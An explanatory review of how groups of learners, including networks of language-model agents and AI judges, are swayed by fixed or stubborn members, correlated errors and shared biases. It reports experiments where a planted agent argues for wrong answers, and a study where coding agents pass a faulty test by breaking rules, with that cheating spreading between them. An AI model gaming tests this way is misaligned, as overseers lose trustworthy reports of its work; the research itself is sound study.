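*Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) studies Bayesian learners who are slightly wrong about other people's tastes. Each learner receives one private signal about the state of the world at the start, and afterwards only observes the actions of randomly chosen others. Those actions depend on tastes as well as beliefs, and some people always act the same way, like fake reviewers of a product. Learners who know the true mix of tastes learn the true state. But an arbitrarily small error about that mix can make everyone certain of the same state, regardless of which state is true.

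A simplified case shows how such a small error can have such a large effect. An item's quality lies between 0 and 1. Learners approve the item if they believe its quality exceeds their personal standard. Their standards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the share of learners who approve equals the quality they believe the item has. Another group, 2% of all raters, approves everything, but the learners think this group is only 1%. The true quality is 0.3, and everyone starts out believing that it is.

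The approval rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3, or 31.4%. The learners expected 30.7% and can explain the difference only by a higher quality, so they raise their estimate to 0.307. The learners also observe one another, so their new estimate raises the approval rate to 32.1%, which raises the estimate again. If this happened in every round, the estimate would reach about 0.75 after 100 rounds. Learners who also remembered their earlier observations would raise their estimate more slowly.

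The process can stop only at an estimate q for which the actual and expected approval rates agree:

0.02 + 0.98 · q = 0.01 + 0.99 · q

The only solution is q = 1. The true quality does not appear in the equation, which is what Frick and colleagues mean when they call learning "decoupled" from the truth. Learners who overestimated the share of unconditional approvers would instead end up at the bottom of the scale.

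Fresh outside evidence prevents this. Frick and colleagues contrast their result with a classic one about a lone learner who keeps receiving signals that depend directly on the truth. If that learner is slightly wrong about how the signals work, its final belief is only slightly wrong. By the same reasoning, if Bayesian learners kept seeing new coin tosses, misjudging the number of fixed agents a little should do little harm. The danger arises when learners rely more and more on each other's behaviour while the evidence behind that behaviour gets older.

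The number of possible answers also matters. Frick and colleagues prove that learners choosing among a finite number of answers still find the truth as long as their error about the other learners stays below some threshold, which shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows. This suggests that AI raters that learn mainly from each other would tolerate more misjudgement when giving pass-or-fail labels than when scoring on a fine scale.

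The table compares the learning rules for connected, finite networks. The outcome listed for Bayesian learners who do not know which agents are fixed applies when only a small share of agents are fixed.

| Learning rule | Outside evidence | Outcome with one fixed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes's rule, then averaging (coin model) | Every round, the same for all | Endless wavering, or capture if the network or the fixed agent's error is small enough |
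| Bell curves with constant weight on new observations | Every round | A constant average bias towards the fixed opinion |
| Averaging tallies of evidence | Every round, different for each learner | Learners find the truth, then forget it if the fixed agent claims ever more evidence |
| Repeated averaging (DeGroot) | None | Everyone adopts the fixed opinion |
| Copying a random neighbour (voter model) | None | Everyone adopts the fixed opinion |
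| Random pairwise meetings (gossip) | None | Everyone adopts the fixed opinion; two fixed agents who disagree cause endless fluctuation |
| Averaging with attachment to first opinions (Friedkin–Johnsen) | At most what shaped the first opinions | Learners settle between their first opinions and the fixed one |
| Bayesian, knows who is fixed | Any | None; learners ignore the fixed agent |
| Bayesian, knows the exact fixed share | One private signal each | Learners find the truth |
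| Bayesian, slightly wrong about the fixed share | One private signal each | Learners can all become certain of the same falsehood |

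## How do groups of language models respond to members that never change their answer?

Language models that exchange opinions in experiments usually receive no new outside evidence between rounds, so the closest theoretical models are those without a coin. In those models, a single fixed agent converts everybody unless the learners stay attached to their first opinions. Three studies from 2026 added fixed agents to groups of language models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One reports that a single stubborn agent can take over a discussion, another that even fixing a tenth of the group only breaks up its agreement, and the third that the number needed depends heavily on where the fixed agents are placed. None of the studies retrained a model, so opinions changed only through text in the prompt or through rules that imitate its effect.

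### One stubborn agent in a small group

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) set up groups of four, six or eight agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. They tested six models, from the small Ministral-3-14B to Gemini 3 Flash, on 100 questions about common sense and 100 about choosing the right software tool. Each agent first answered alone and gave a probability for every option. In later rounds it read its neighbours' answers and reasons before revising its own. One agent had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and argue against the others.

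To isolate the stubborn agent's effect, the researchers kept only the questions that all the other agents got right when no agent was stubborn. They then measured the share of agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. In groups of six where every agent read all the others, the share was 33%. In a star network, it was 65% when the stubborn agent was at the centre and 24% when it was at the edge.

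The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts this order. In the long run, a learner's belief is a mixture of its own first belief and its neighbours' average. Call the weight on the neighbours ψ. In a complete network where each learner gives the stubborn agent a share w of its attention, the formulas of Abedini and colleagues imply that learners end up this fraction of the way to the stubborn opinion:

ψw / [1 − ψ(1 − w)]

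With ψ = 0.8 and equal attention to five neighbours (w = 0.2), the result is 0.44. The next table compares the measured damage with predictions for the same ψ. One column gives changed answers and the others give average shifts in belief, so only the order is comparable.

| Position of the stubborn agent | Measured: right agents turned wrong, groups of six | Predicted shift in belief, 6 agents | Predicted shift in belief, 100 agents |
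|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Complete network | 33% | 44% | 4% |
| Edge of a star | 24% | 28% | 2% |

A larger group protects its members unless the stubborn agent is at the centre. Group size made no difference in Ghaderi and Srikant's version of the model, because extra neighbours diluted a learner's first opinion. In the present version, that opinion keeps a constant share of the total weight. The experimental results fit this version better, since damage generally fell as groups grew from four to eight members, though that is a narrow range.

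How much a larger group dilutes the stubborn agent's influence also depends on how persuasive that agent is. If it held a fifth of everyone's attention regardless of group size, the prediction for a complete network would stay at 44%.

The damage varied greatly between models. When the learners were set to middling stubbornness and persuasiveness, 49% of agents with the right answer switched to a wrong one with Ministral-3-14B, but only 9% did with GPT-OSS-120B, averaged over the three positions. The average across the five models for which Abedini and colleagues report this figure is 22%. The results by position given above have a higher average, 41%, because they include a sixth model and other settings for the learners. Much of the damage in that higher figure therefore probably comes from learners whose instructions made them easy to persuade.

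### Do language models average what they hear?

The Friedkin–Johnsen model fitted these discussions closely. When fitted to all ten rounds, it accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in beliefs, depending on the language model and the question set. When fitted only to the rounds up to the seventh, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports a similar result for other language models, except Mistral Large. It estimates agents' susceptibility to their peers at 0.82 to 0.98, where 1 means no attachment to the first opinion.

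These scores overstate how well the model predicts, because opinions often change little from one round to the next and a forecast of no change would also score well. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, instead scored predictions of the changes between rounds. On discussions not used for fitting, the Friedkin–Johnsen model accounted for only 4% to 12% of the variation in those changes, and plain averaging did about as well.

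A stubborn agent also makes departures from averaging hard to detect. An average always lies within the range of the opinions that go into it, so a revision outside that range would show that a member was not averaging. But if one member is almost certain of a wrong answer and the rest are almost certain of the right one, their opinions cover nearly the whole scale, and almost any revision would fall within that range.

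Pokharel and Dantu tested three agents in a ring, none of them stubborn, that diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms. In each of five rounds, each agent read one neighbour's answer. They ran each of three models three times on each of ten cases. With Llama-3.1-70B, an agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value in 77% of runs. This happened in 23% of runs with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

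To explain these rises, Pokharel and Dantu give each agent a hidden anchor, a belief of its own that keeps pulling its stated opinion whatever the neighbours say:

new opinion = own + α · (neighbour − own) + β · (anchor − own)

Suppose all three agents start at 0.60 and have an anchor of 0.95. Since they already agree, averaging alone would leave them at 0.60. With β = 0.34, the average estimate for Llama, they reach 0.72 after one round and 0.91 after five.

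In new Llama discussions, the anchor rule explained 44% of the variation in changes, compared with about 5% for the averaging rules. It did no better than averaging for Qwen and far worse for gpt-oss, so only the Llama results support hidden anchors. The anchors also did not reliably point to the right diagnosis. Llama's groups settled on it in 43% of runs, and the other two models' groups did so in 57%.

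If the anchor is real, it acts like a fixed agent linked to every learner. Copies of the same model presumably have similar anchors, which could exert a constant, shared pull on the group's answers even though every visible member can change its answer.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured the updating rule more directly in eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each test gave the model a claim, an estimate it had supposedly already stated and a peer's estimate, then asked for an updated one. Dhayalkar calculated the updated estimate by averaging the possible two-digit answers, weighted by the model's probability for each, rather than sampling a single answer. The tests combined seven starting estimates, seven peer estimates, four wordings and 45 claims. Together with tests that showed no peer estimate, they gave 73,080 measurements across the eight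 models.

If a model averaged its estimate with a peer's, its new estimate would fall between the two. Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of updates landed outside that range, and between 5% and 24% moved away from the peer's estimate. For example, if a model at 35% is shown a peer's estimate of 65%, a move to 50% is consistent with averaging, a move to 80% overshoots the peer, and a move to 20% is away from the peer.

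Not all of this was a reaction to the peer, because the models also changed their estimates when the prompt only asked them to reconsider. When Dhayalkar counted only the moves that ran against this drift, the share outside the range fell to between 4% and 38%. Some of the moves away from a peer may also be drift, so they do not show the kind of opponent link that makes learners in the coin model settle on different answers.

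The same numerical opinion also had different effects depending on how it was worded. In simulated groups of Qwen2.5-3B with identical networks, starting opinions and meetings, the final average opinion was 0.30 when every message sounded certain and 0.61 when every message sounded unsure. An averaging model whose weights depend only on the network's links cannot reproduce this difference.

Even agents that average their opinions can end up far from their starting average if language distorts the opinions they exchange. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this with 20 agents debating whether an invented town should expand its railway or keep its roads. A program outside the language model stored each agent's belief as a number. The model turned that number into a remark, a second call to the model turned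 the remark back into a number, and each listener then updated its belief using a fixed formula.

When all the agents were easy to persuade, they should have settled on a shared belief near their starting average of 0.50. They settled at 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.44 with its smaller version, but at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Claude's remarks tended to exaggerate opposition to the railway, so listeners read a belief of 0.35 as 0.24. Each misreading was small, but they added up as agents adopted the distorted belief and passed it on. The same distortion had less effect on agents that held firmly to their first opinions.

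### Can a group reach a falsehood without a fixed member?

A group of language models can reach a wrong consensus even without a fixed member, which makes it harder to attribute such a consensus to a fixed member when there is one. Dhayalkar ran groups of 12 agents for eight rounds, with none of the agents fixed. Two of the claims they discussed were false: that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that humans use only 10% of their brains. On these claims, groups of Qwen2.5-7B finished with an average belief of 0.73, groups of Gemma-3-4B with 0.79, and groups of Llama-3.1-8B with 0.14.

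Small shifts add up over repeated rounds. If each round raises the average belief by 0.02, 25 rounds raise it by 0.5. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, agreed with whatever claim it read, true or false. A typical exchange raised the average belief of a pair by about 0.25 on false claims and 0.23 on true ones.

Dhayalkar's theory treats the shift as constant, and a constant upward shift would eventually make any group certain. In practice, the shift varies with the opinion, the claim and the wording. Across all 15 false claims, the average shift for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B was slightly downward, yet their groups moved upward on the two claims they discussed. A pairwise test on a broad set of claims can therefore miss the claims that a group will get wrong.

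Model size alone did not determine whether a model accepted the false claims, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen rejected those that the 7-billion version accepted. But all eight models are small by current standards, and the claims are familiar myths. The results show that such experiments need a comparison group without fixed members, but they do not show that current large models would believe the same myths.

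### What did a fixed tenth do to 10,000 agents?

Running 10,000 live agents would have been too expensive, so Dhayalkar turned each model's measured updates into a rule and used it to simulate the agents. In each of 30 rounds, every learner received a number from one random neighbour and updated by that rule. Each model's 1,620 runs covered 27 networks, three starting averages, four claims, and groups in which 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of agents never changed their answer.

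Raising the share of members with fixed opinions to 10% moved the final average opinion by at most 0.15. But the groups stopped agreeing, if agreement means a standard deviation of opinions below 0.12. The table shows the share of runs that reached agreement.

| Model | Agreement, nobody fixed | Agreement, 10% fixed | Do simulated groups reject the false claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% | Yes |
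| Mistral-7B | 91.4% | 9.9% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.7% | 16.7% | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.7% | 25.9% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.4% | 70.4% | Mostly no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 83.3% | Mostly no |

Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents "fragment rather than capture" a population. The design supports a weaker conclusion, because the fixed agents assigned a 0.95 probability to all four claims. They were wrong about the Great Wall and the brain, but right that water expands when it freezes. The fourth claim, that a randomly chosen American adult has a passport, has no settled answer.

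The 0.15 shift is an average over all four claims. On the true claim, learners that already believed it had little room to move towards 0.95. If all of the shift came from the two false claims, it would be 0.30 on those, enough to move a group from leaning against a false claim to leaning towards it. Separate results for each claim would show whether this happened.

The loss of agreement is also ambiguous. Suppose the learners agree perfectly on 0.3 while a tenth of the population stays at 0.95. The standard deviation of the whole population is then

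√(0.1 × 0.9) × (0.95 − 0.3) = 0.195

which fails the test even though no two learners disagree. If the fixed agents count towards the spread, a fixed share of 10% makes agreement impossible whenever the learners' average is below 0.55. The four models with the largest falls are the four that reject the false claims, just as this explanation predicts.

The gap between the learners and the fixed agents' 0.95 can't explain all of the disagreement. Llama's groups reached agreement in none of the runs with 10% fixed agents, including those about freezing water, where the learners generally stay high and the gap should be small. The learners probably also disagree among themselves, and measuring their spread without the fixed agents would show how much.

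The result also comes only from simulation. Dhayalkar checked the measured rules against the live groups of 12 and found that one-step errors were 1.3 to 4 times as large with plain averaging. But those groups contained no fixed agents, so the check did not cover a live model repeatedly receiving the same fixed opinion.

### How many fixed agents overturn a convention?

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied agreement where no answer is right. In the naming game, two agents meet, each says one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. To simulate 10,000 agents without calling a model each time, the researchers used the probability of saying each word after every possible memory, for each of four models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

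All the learners began with memories full of agreement on one word, while the fixed agents always said the other. The critical share is the smallest share of fixed agents that overturned the original word in at least half of 200 runs. In the most uneven network, the median critical share was 2.6% when the fixed agents occupied the hubs (the best-connected positions), 16.0% when they were placed at random, and 34.9% when they occupied the positions with the fewest links.

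Unlike a gradual shift in opinion, this change has a tipping point. A simple rule shows why. Suppose each learner says whatever word most of its last five partners said, c is the share of its partners that are fixed, and x is the share of learners now using the new word. A partner says the new word with probability

e = c + (1 − c) · x

and the next value of x is the chance that at least three of five partners say it. At c = 0.15, x settles at about 6%, because too few converted learners exist to convert the rest. At c = 0.18, it keeps rising until everyone uses the new word. The boundary is about 0.165.

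This is close to the median for random positions partly by luck, since the models do not simply follow the majority. In the same uneven network with random positions, the median share of fixed agents needed to overturn a model's preferred word was 15% for GPT-4o, 26% for Llama and 37% for QwQ-32B. For the less preferred word, it was 9%, 0.1% and 14%, respectively. Llama sometimes abandoned its less preferred word with no fixed agents present, while some conventions were overturned only when every agent was committed to the new word.

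Passaro and colleagues also cite earlier work that found critical shares of 25% in experiments with people and 2% to 67% in AI populations where any two members could meet, so there is no general safe number here either.

Akbar and colleagues found no tipping point as they raised the share of committed agents in their debates from 5% to 40%. The other agents' average opinion rose smoothly. Their updating formula guarantees this, because each step moves an agent's belief by an amount proportional to its distance from what the agent hears. With their settings, the formula implies that the other agents eventually move about 8% of the way to the committed opinion when 10% of agents are committed, 14% when 20% are, and 25% when 40% are. A tipping point requires a rule, such as following the majority, under which a small increase in exposure can suddenly change the response.

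### Why do the studies disagree about capture?

The three main studies differ in almost every respect that the theory suggests should matter.

| | Abedini and colleagues | Dhayalkar | Passaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Questions with right answers | Four claims, two of them false | Two words, neither correct |
| Agents | 4 to 8 live agents | 10,000 following measured rules | 10,000 following extracted rules |
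| Message | Answers with reasons | A percentage | A word |
| Fixed share | 12.5% to 25% | Up to 10% | As many as needed |
| Length | 10 rounds | 30 rounds | Up to 100,000 rounds |
| Outcome | Right agents turned wrong | Average opinion and its spread | Whether the old word falls |

The first study's single stubborn agent made up 17% of its group of six, a larger share than the 10% of agents that were fixed in Dhayalkar's study. Learners also heard from it more often. In a fully connected group, they read the stubborn agent's argument in all ten rounds, while Dhayalkar's learners met a fixed agent about three times in 30 rounds and received only a number each time.

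The Friedkin–Johnsen model can roughly fit both results. In a large network where learners have ψ = 0.8, fixed members making up 10% of the group shift the learners 29% of the way to the fixed opinion. From a starting belief of 0.5, that is a rise of 0.13, close to Dhayalkar's upper limit. Learners with no attachment to their first opinion that moved halfway to each number they received would cover 79% of the distance in 30 rounds. Something clearly made Dhayalkar's learners move less than that. The measured rules keep no record of an agent's first opinion, so the most likely source of resistance is the language model's own estimate of whether the claim is true, which influences every update much as attachment to a first opinion would.

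A convention offers less resistance of that kind. A model may favor one word, but no fact makes the other word wrong, and the game rewards it for matching its partners. Once some learners switch, those who keep the old word start to lose points. The game also lasts long enough for a slow change to finish, whereas 30 rounds may be too few.

In live discussion, a fixed minority can have more influence than an averaging model predicts. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), persistently biased agents shifted neutral agents running on Llama 3.2 faster and further than a Friedkin–Johnsen calculation predicted. Two biased agents were enough for a measurable shift, and adding more increased it. The neutral agents adopted the minority's arguments more readily than its position, so similar explanations are poor evidence that agents agree.

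The experiments do not support the idea that a fixed minority of language models is harmless. They suggest that its success in swaying learners depends on how often they hear from it, whether it gives reasons, and whether they already know something that contradicts it. None of the experiments reproduces the endless wavering of the coin model, which would require new evidence to keep pushing the learners back towards the truth.

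### Does the shape of the network matter?

Dhayalkar's title denies that network structure affects the outcome, while the other two studies find large effects. The studies tested different features of a network. Dhayalkar tested the average number of links and algebraic connectivity, a measure of how tightly a network is connected. Neither explained any of the variation in the final average opinion on its own. In the live groups, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

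We would expect the first result from classical averaging theory, in which connectivity determines how quickly opinions converge. If influence is equal in both directions, the average opinion stays where it started in any network, so connectivity cannot explain where the group ends up. Connectivity also explains little about the outcome in the theory of fixed agents, where size and density hardly matter when positions are random.

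Dhayalkar did not compare positions in the network, but the convention study did. The critical share was smallest when the fixed agents were at hubs, under every condition tested, apart from some ties. Hubs' larger number of links explains most of this advantage. The last column of the next table shows the fixed agents' approximate share of all link ends at the median critical share, calculated from the link counts that Passaro and colleagues report.

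| Position of the fixed agents | Critical share | Agents out of 10,000 | Share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 260 | 16% |
| Random | 16.0% | 1,600 | 16% |
| Fewest links | 34.9% | 3,490 | 17% |

The hubs have about 55 links each, while the average member has fewer than nine, so 260 hubs take part in about as many conversations as 1,600 random members. The three critical shares are almost the same when measured by conversations. These are medians across several models and word pairs, so the match might not hold for a particular model or word pair. But it suggests that, for a panel of AI raters, the share of labels each rater reads that come from fixed raters would be a better quantity to watch than the share of raters that are fixed.

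Some conventions also took up to 12 times as long to form in sparse networks as in a complete network. In two of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the shape of the network changed which word won. GPT-4o, for example, settled on "tall" in at least 99.5% of runs in complete networks, but on "short" in at least 94.5% of runs when every agent had four neighbours. Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" in complete networks of 1,000 or more, but always did when each had four neighbours. Constantly reshuffling the neighbours removed that agreement, so it depends on small groups of agents meeting repeatedly and agreeing locally first.

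In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), the model determined whether opinions changed, and the links between agents affected how far a change spread. In one set of runs, only 30% of Llama agents began with a positive opinion, but the population shifted strongly toward it when few links joined like-minded agents. When links joined only like-minded agents, both opinions largely persisted.

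Behaviour can also spread between linked agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Each of 12 networks had 256 live agents. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the rest, the learners, each saw six neighbours' code from the previous round. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. The planted cheater cannot have caused all of this cheating, because at most six agents, about 3% of the learners, could see its code at first. In a separate test, agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail. Cheating reached 34% in randomly linked networks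 and 26% in clustered ones, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. All the agents in these networks ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which Vaid showed it a teammate's accepted cheat.

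## Do AI raters have independent evidence of the truth?

In the coin model, the tosses keep pulling the learners back towards the truth because each toss is new evidence and the learners interpret it correctly. AI raters often have neither advantage.

Test results, answers that a program can check, or human labels could give AI raters the kind of evidence that the coin provides. But many AI raters have only their own reading of the item.

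### Why rereading an item is not a new toss

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, study jurors who all see the same evidence. This evidence may mislead even someone who interprets it perfectly, for instance if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. They prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1.

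Suppose that 90% of items point to the right label when read properly, and that each reading is proper 80% of the time, independently of the others. One reading gives the right label with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The majority of several hundred readings is right about 90% of the time, and adding more readings doesn't improve its accuracy. If the readings were independent, like coin tosses, the majority's accuracy would not have this limit.

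Repeated readings by one model provide even less independent evidence, because the model tends to misread an item the same way each time. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked the same judge repeatedly and took the majority answer. On a benchmark of deliberately tricky comparisons, the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. The errors of repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for judges from the developer MiniMax.

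A formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into a number of independent votes. If each vote has variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, the average of k votes has variance σ² · [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k. The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

**n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]**

Five readings with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.95), or 1.04 votes.

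Repetition removes random noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it took an average of 11 trials for a judge's majority verdict to match its own 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. But the 50-trial verdict can still be wrong.

A rater that rereads the item in every round therefore reaches roughly the same reading each time, right or wrong. It is much like an agent in the Friedkin–Johnsen model that stays attached to its first opinion, and has little in common with a learner who watches repeated coin flips.

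### How many votes is a panel worth?

Panels combine several models in the hope that different models might mislabel different items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. These nine models come from seven developers, and none was shown another's labels.

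Two of the tasks, MNLI and SNLI, involve judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A third, AlphaNLI, involves choosing which of two hypotheses better explains what happened. Each of these three tests used 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled, and the most common human label counted as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better.

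The study scored each judge 1 for every item it got wrong and 0 for every item it got right, then calculated the correlation between these scores for all 36 pairs of judges. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the panel of nine judges was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.56.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
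|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from simulated judges with the same error rates as the real ones. On MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, the simulated judges are also matched for how much people disagreed about the items.

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong about 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if the judges were independent. They agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong about 29 of them, an error rate of 9%, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. A learning rater that treated nine matching labels as nine independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident.

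Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the randomness of the output hardly changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. Using judges from different developers did not help much. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, and a panel of the best judge from each family had an effective number of 1.93.

Some of the 51 shared errors may not be errors. People disagreed a lot about 36 of them, so the most common human label may not be the right answer for those items. Still, on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the AI panel was worth only 2.67 votes. The study also estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but this comparison is biased in favor of people. The study drew their labels from the same pool that defined the correct answer, so a mistake shared by most people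 was counted as correct.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, so better models will not necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

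Panels do better when their members solve a problem themselves instead of judging someone else's answer. *LLMs as a Jury* measured how often a whole panel agreed on a wrong answer. This happened on none of 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 3% of graduate science questions, and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. A numerical answer can be wrong in many ways, so wrong answers tend to differ and the correct one stands out. With pass-or-fail labels, all the raters who err on an item give it the same wrong label.

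### What agreement can hide

The effective number of votes summarises dependence between judges in a single figure. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) instead models which judges tend to agree with each other. An Ising model gives each judge a tendency towards one label and each pair of judges a coupling that makes them more or less likely to vote alike.

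In their example, judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike and judge 2 usually differs from them. Judge 1 now votes no, while judges 2 and 3 vote yes. A calculation that uses each judge's correct error rates but treats the votes as independent puts the probability of yes at 97%. But judges 1 and 3 have split, which is unusual, and this exact pattern has a probability of 0.0048 if the answer is no and 0.00019 if it is yes. With even odds at the start, the probability of yes is

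0.00019 / (0.00019 + 0.0048) = 0.04

The numbers are contrived, since judges 1 and 3 usually vote for the wrong label. A theorem in the same paper covers judges who are each better than chance. When the true label is yes, they agree strongly, usually on yes but sometimes on no. When it is no, they lean towards no but agree less. If a method treats their votes as independent, it answers no when they agree strongly on no, even though the true label is yes, and adding judges doesn't fix this. Taking the strength of agreement into account leads to fewer and fewer mistakes as judges are added.

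Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested six AI judges on real data. Their method learned the pattern of dependence from the votes, without using the true labels.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a passage relevant to a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These gains cast doubt on the broader conclusion in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that better ways of combining votes cannot overcome correlated errors. The paper's best stable method closed only 11% of the gap to independent judges, but the paper did not test a model like the Ising model. The items and panels differed, so running the Ising model on the nine judges' votes would be a fairer comparison. But no method can help when a shared mistake and a shared correct answer produce the same pattern of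 votes.

### When every learner misreads the evidence in the same way

Suppose a network of AI raters is estimating how often model A's answers are better than model B's. The true figure is 60%, and each new question is a fresh toss. But the raters all favour long answers, B's answers are longer, and so the raters mistake a quarter of A's wins for losses. They see A winning

0.6 × 0.75 = 45%

of the time. If they take this figure at face value, they settle on 0.45 and rank B above A. No rater is fixed, and further questions only make them more certain.

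Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what a Bayesian learner ends up believing in such cases. As *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states the theorem, belief concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from what the learner observes, whether or not any candidate fits exactly. If two candidates fit equally well, belief may never settle, so even a single learner with no fixed agent around it could waver between them forever.

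*Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe, 2015) extends this to networks whose members make different observations. Each learner multiplies its neighbours' beliefs instead of averaging them as in the coin model. The network settles on the candidate with the smallest total divergence from its members' observations. By this rule, if half the raters saw A winning 45% of the time and the other half, with an opposite bias, saw 75%, they would together settle on the true 60% because their biases cancel. Adding raters would not remove a bias they all shared.

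A shared bias can therefore have the same effect as a large, unidentified bloc of fixed raters. In the coin model with a peer weight of 0.25 and a true value of 0.6, about 18% of the network would have to be fixed on 0.45 to bring the learners to that value. A shared bias can also produce errors that no fixed bloc could. At the same peer weight, agents fixed on 0.2 can never bring the learners to 0.2, but raters that mistook two-thirds of A's wins for losses would settle on exactly that value.

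More frequent evidence reduces the influence of a bloc of raters with fixed opinions, but it strengthens a shared bias if the raters misread the new evidence in the same way. A test for fixed opinions also wouldn't detect the shared bias, because every rater readily changes its estimate when it sees new comparisons.

The nine judges did share some biases. On 26 of the 51 MNLI items that they all got wrong, the panel chose "contradiction" when most people did not, although contradiction was the right label for only 16.5% of all items. On RewardBench, all nine leaned towards the response labelled A, despite instructions not to. The study had randomised which response came first, so this bias could not consistently favour the better or worse response. Developers can use the same method against any bias they know about, if they can randomise the feature that triggers it.

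Calculation can correct other known biases. If we know that a rater misses a quarter of A's wins, we can divide the 45% win rate it reports for A by 0.75 to recover the true 60%. In Li's theory, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because its votes can be reversed. But we can't tell which way the raters err from their agreement with each other. That takes outside evidence, such as items with trusted human labels.

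### Where outside evidence is plentiful and where it is scarce

| What the rater labels | Possible outside evidence | How much is available for one item |
|---|---|---|
| Code that can be run | Test results | Plenty, if someone writes new tests |
| Problems with a known answer | Comparison with that answer | One check, which usually decides the matter |
| Forecasts | What happens | One result, often long after the label |
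| Toxicity, relevance or helpfulness | Human labels | A few, at a cost for each |
| Long reports or open-ended advice | Expert review | Little, and experts may disagree |

For code, only a test on new inputs provides new evidence, and even that test can share a flaw with earlier ones. For toxicity or helpfulness, human opinion is part of what the label means, so there may be no independent fact to check people's judgments against.

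AI raters are often used where outside evidence is hard to get. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes that developers use AI judges for code when running tests or getting large-scale human review is impractical. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual compromise, in which people label a small set of outputs and an AI judge labels a much larger one.

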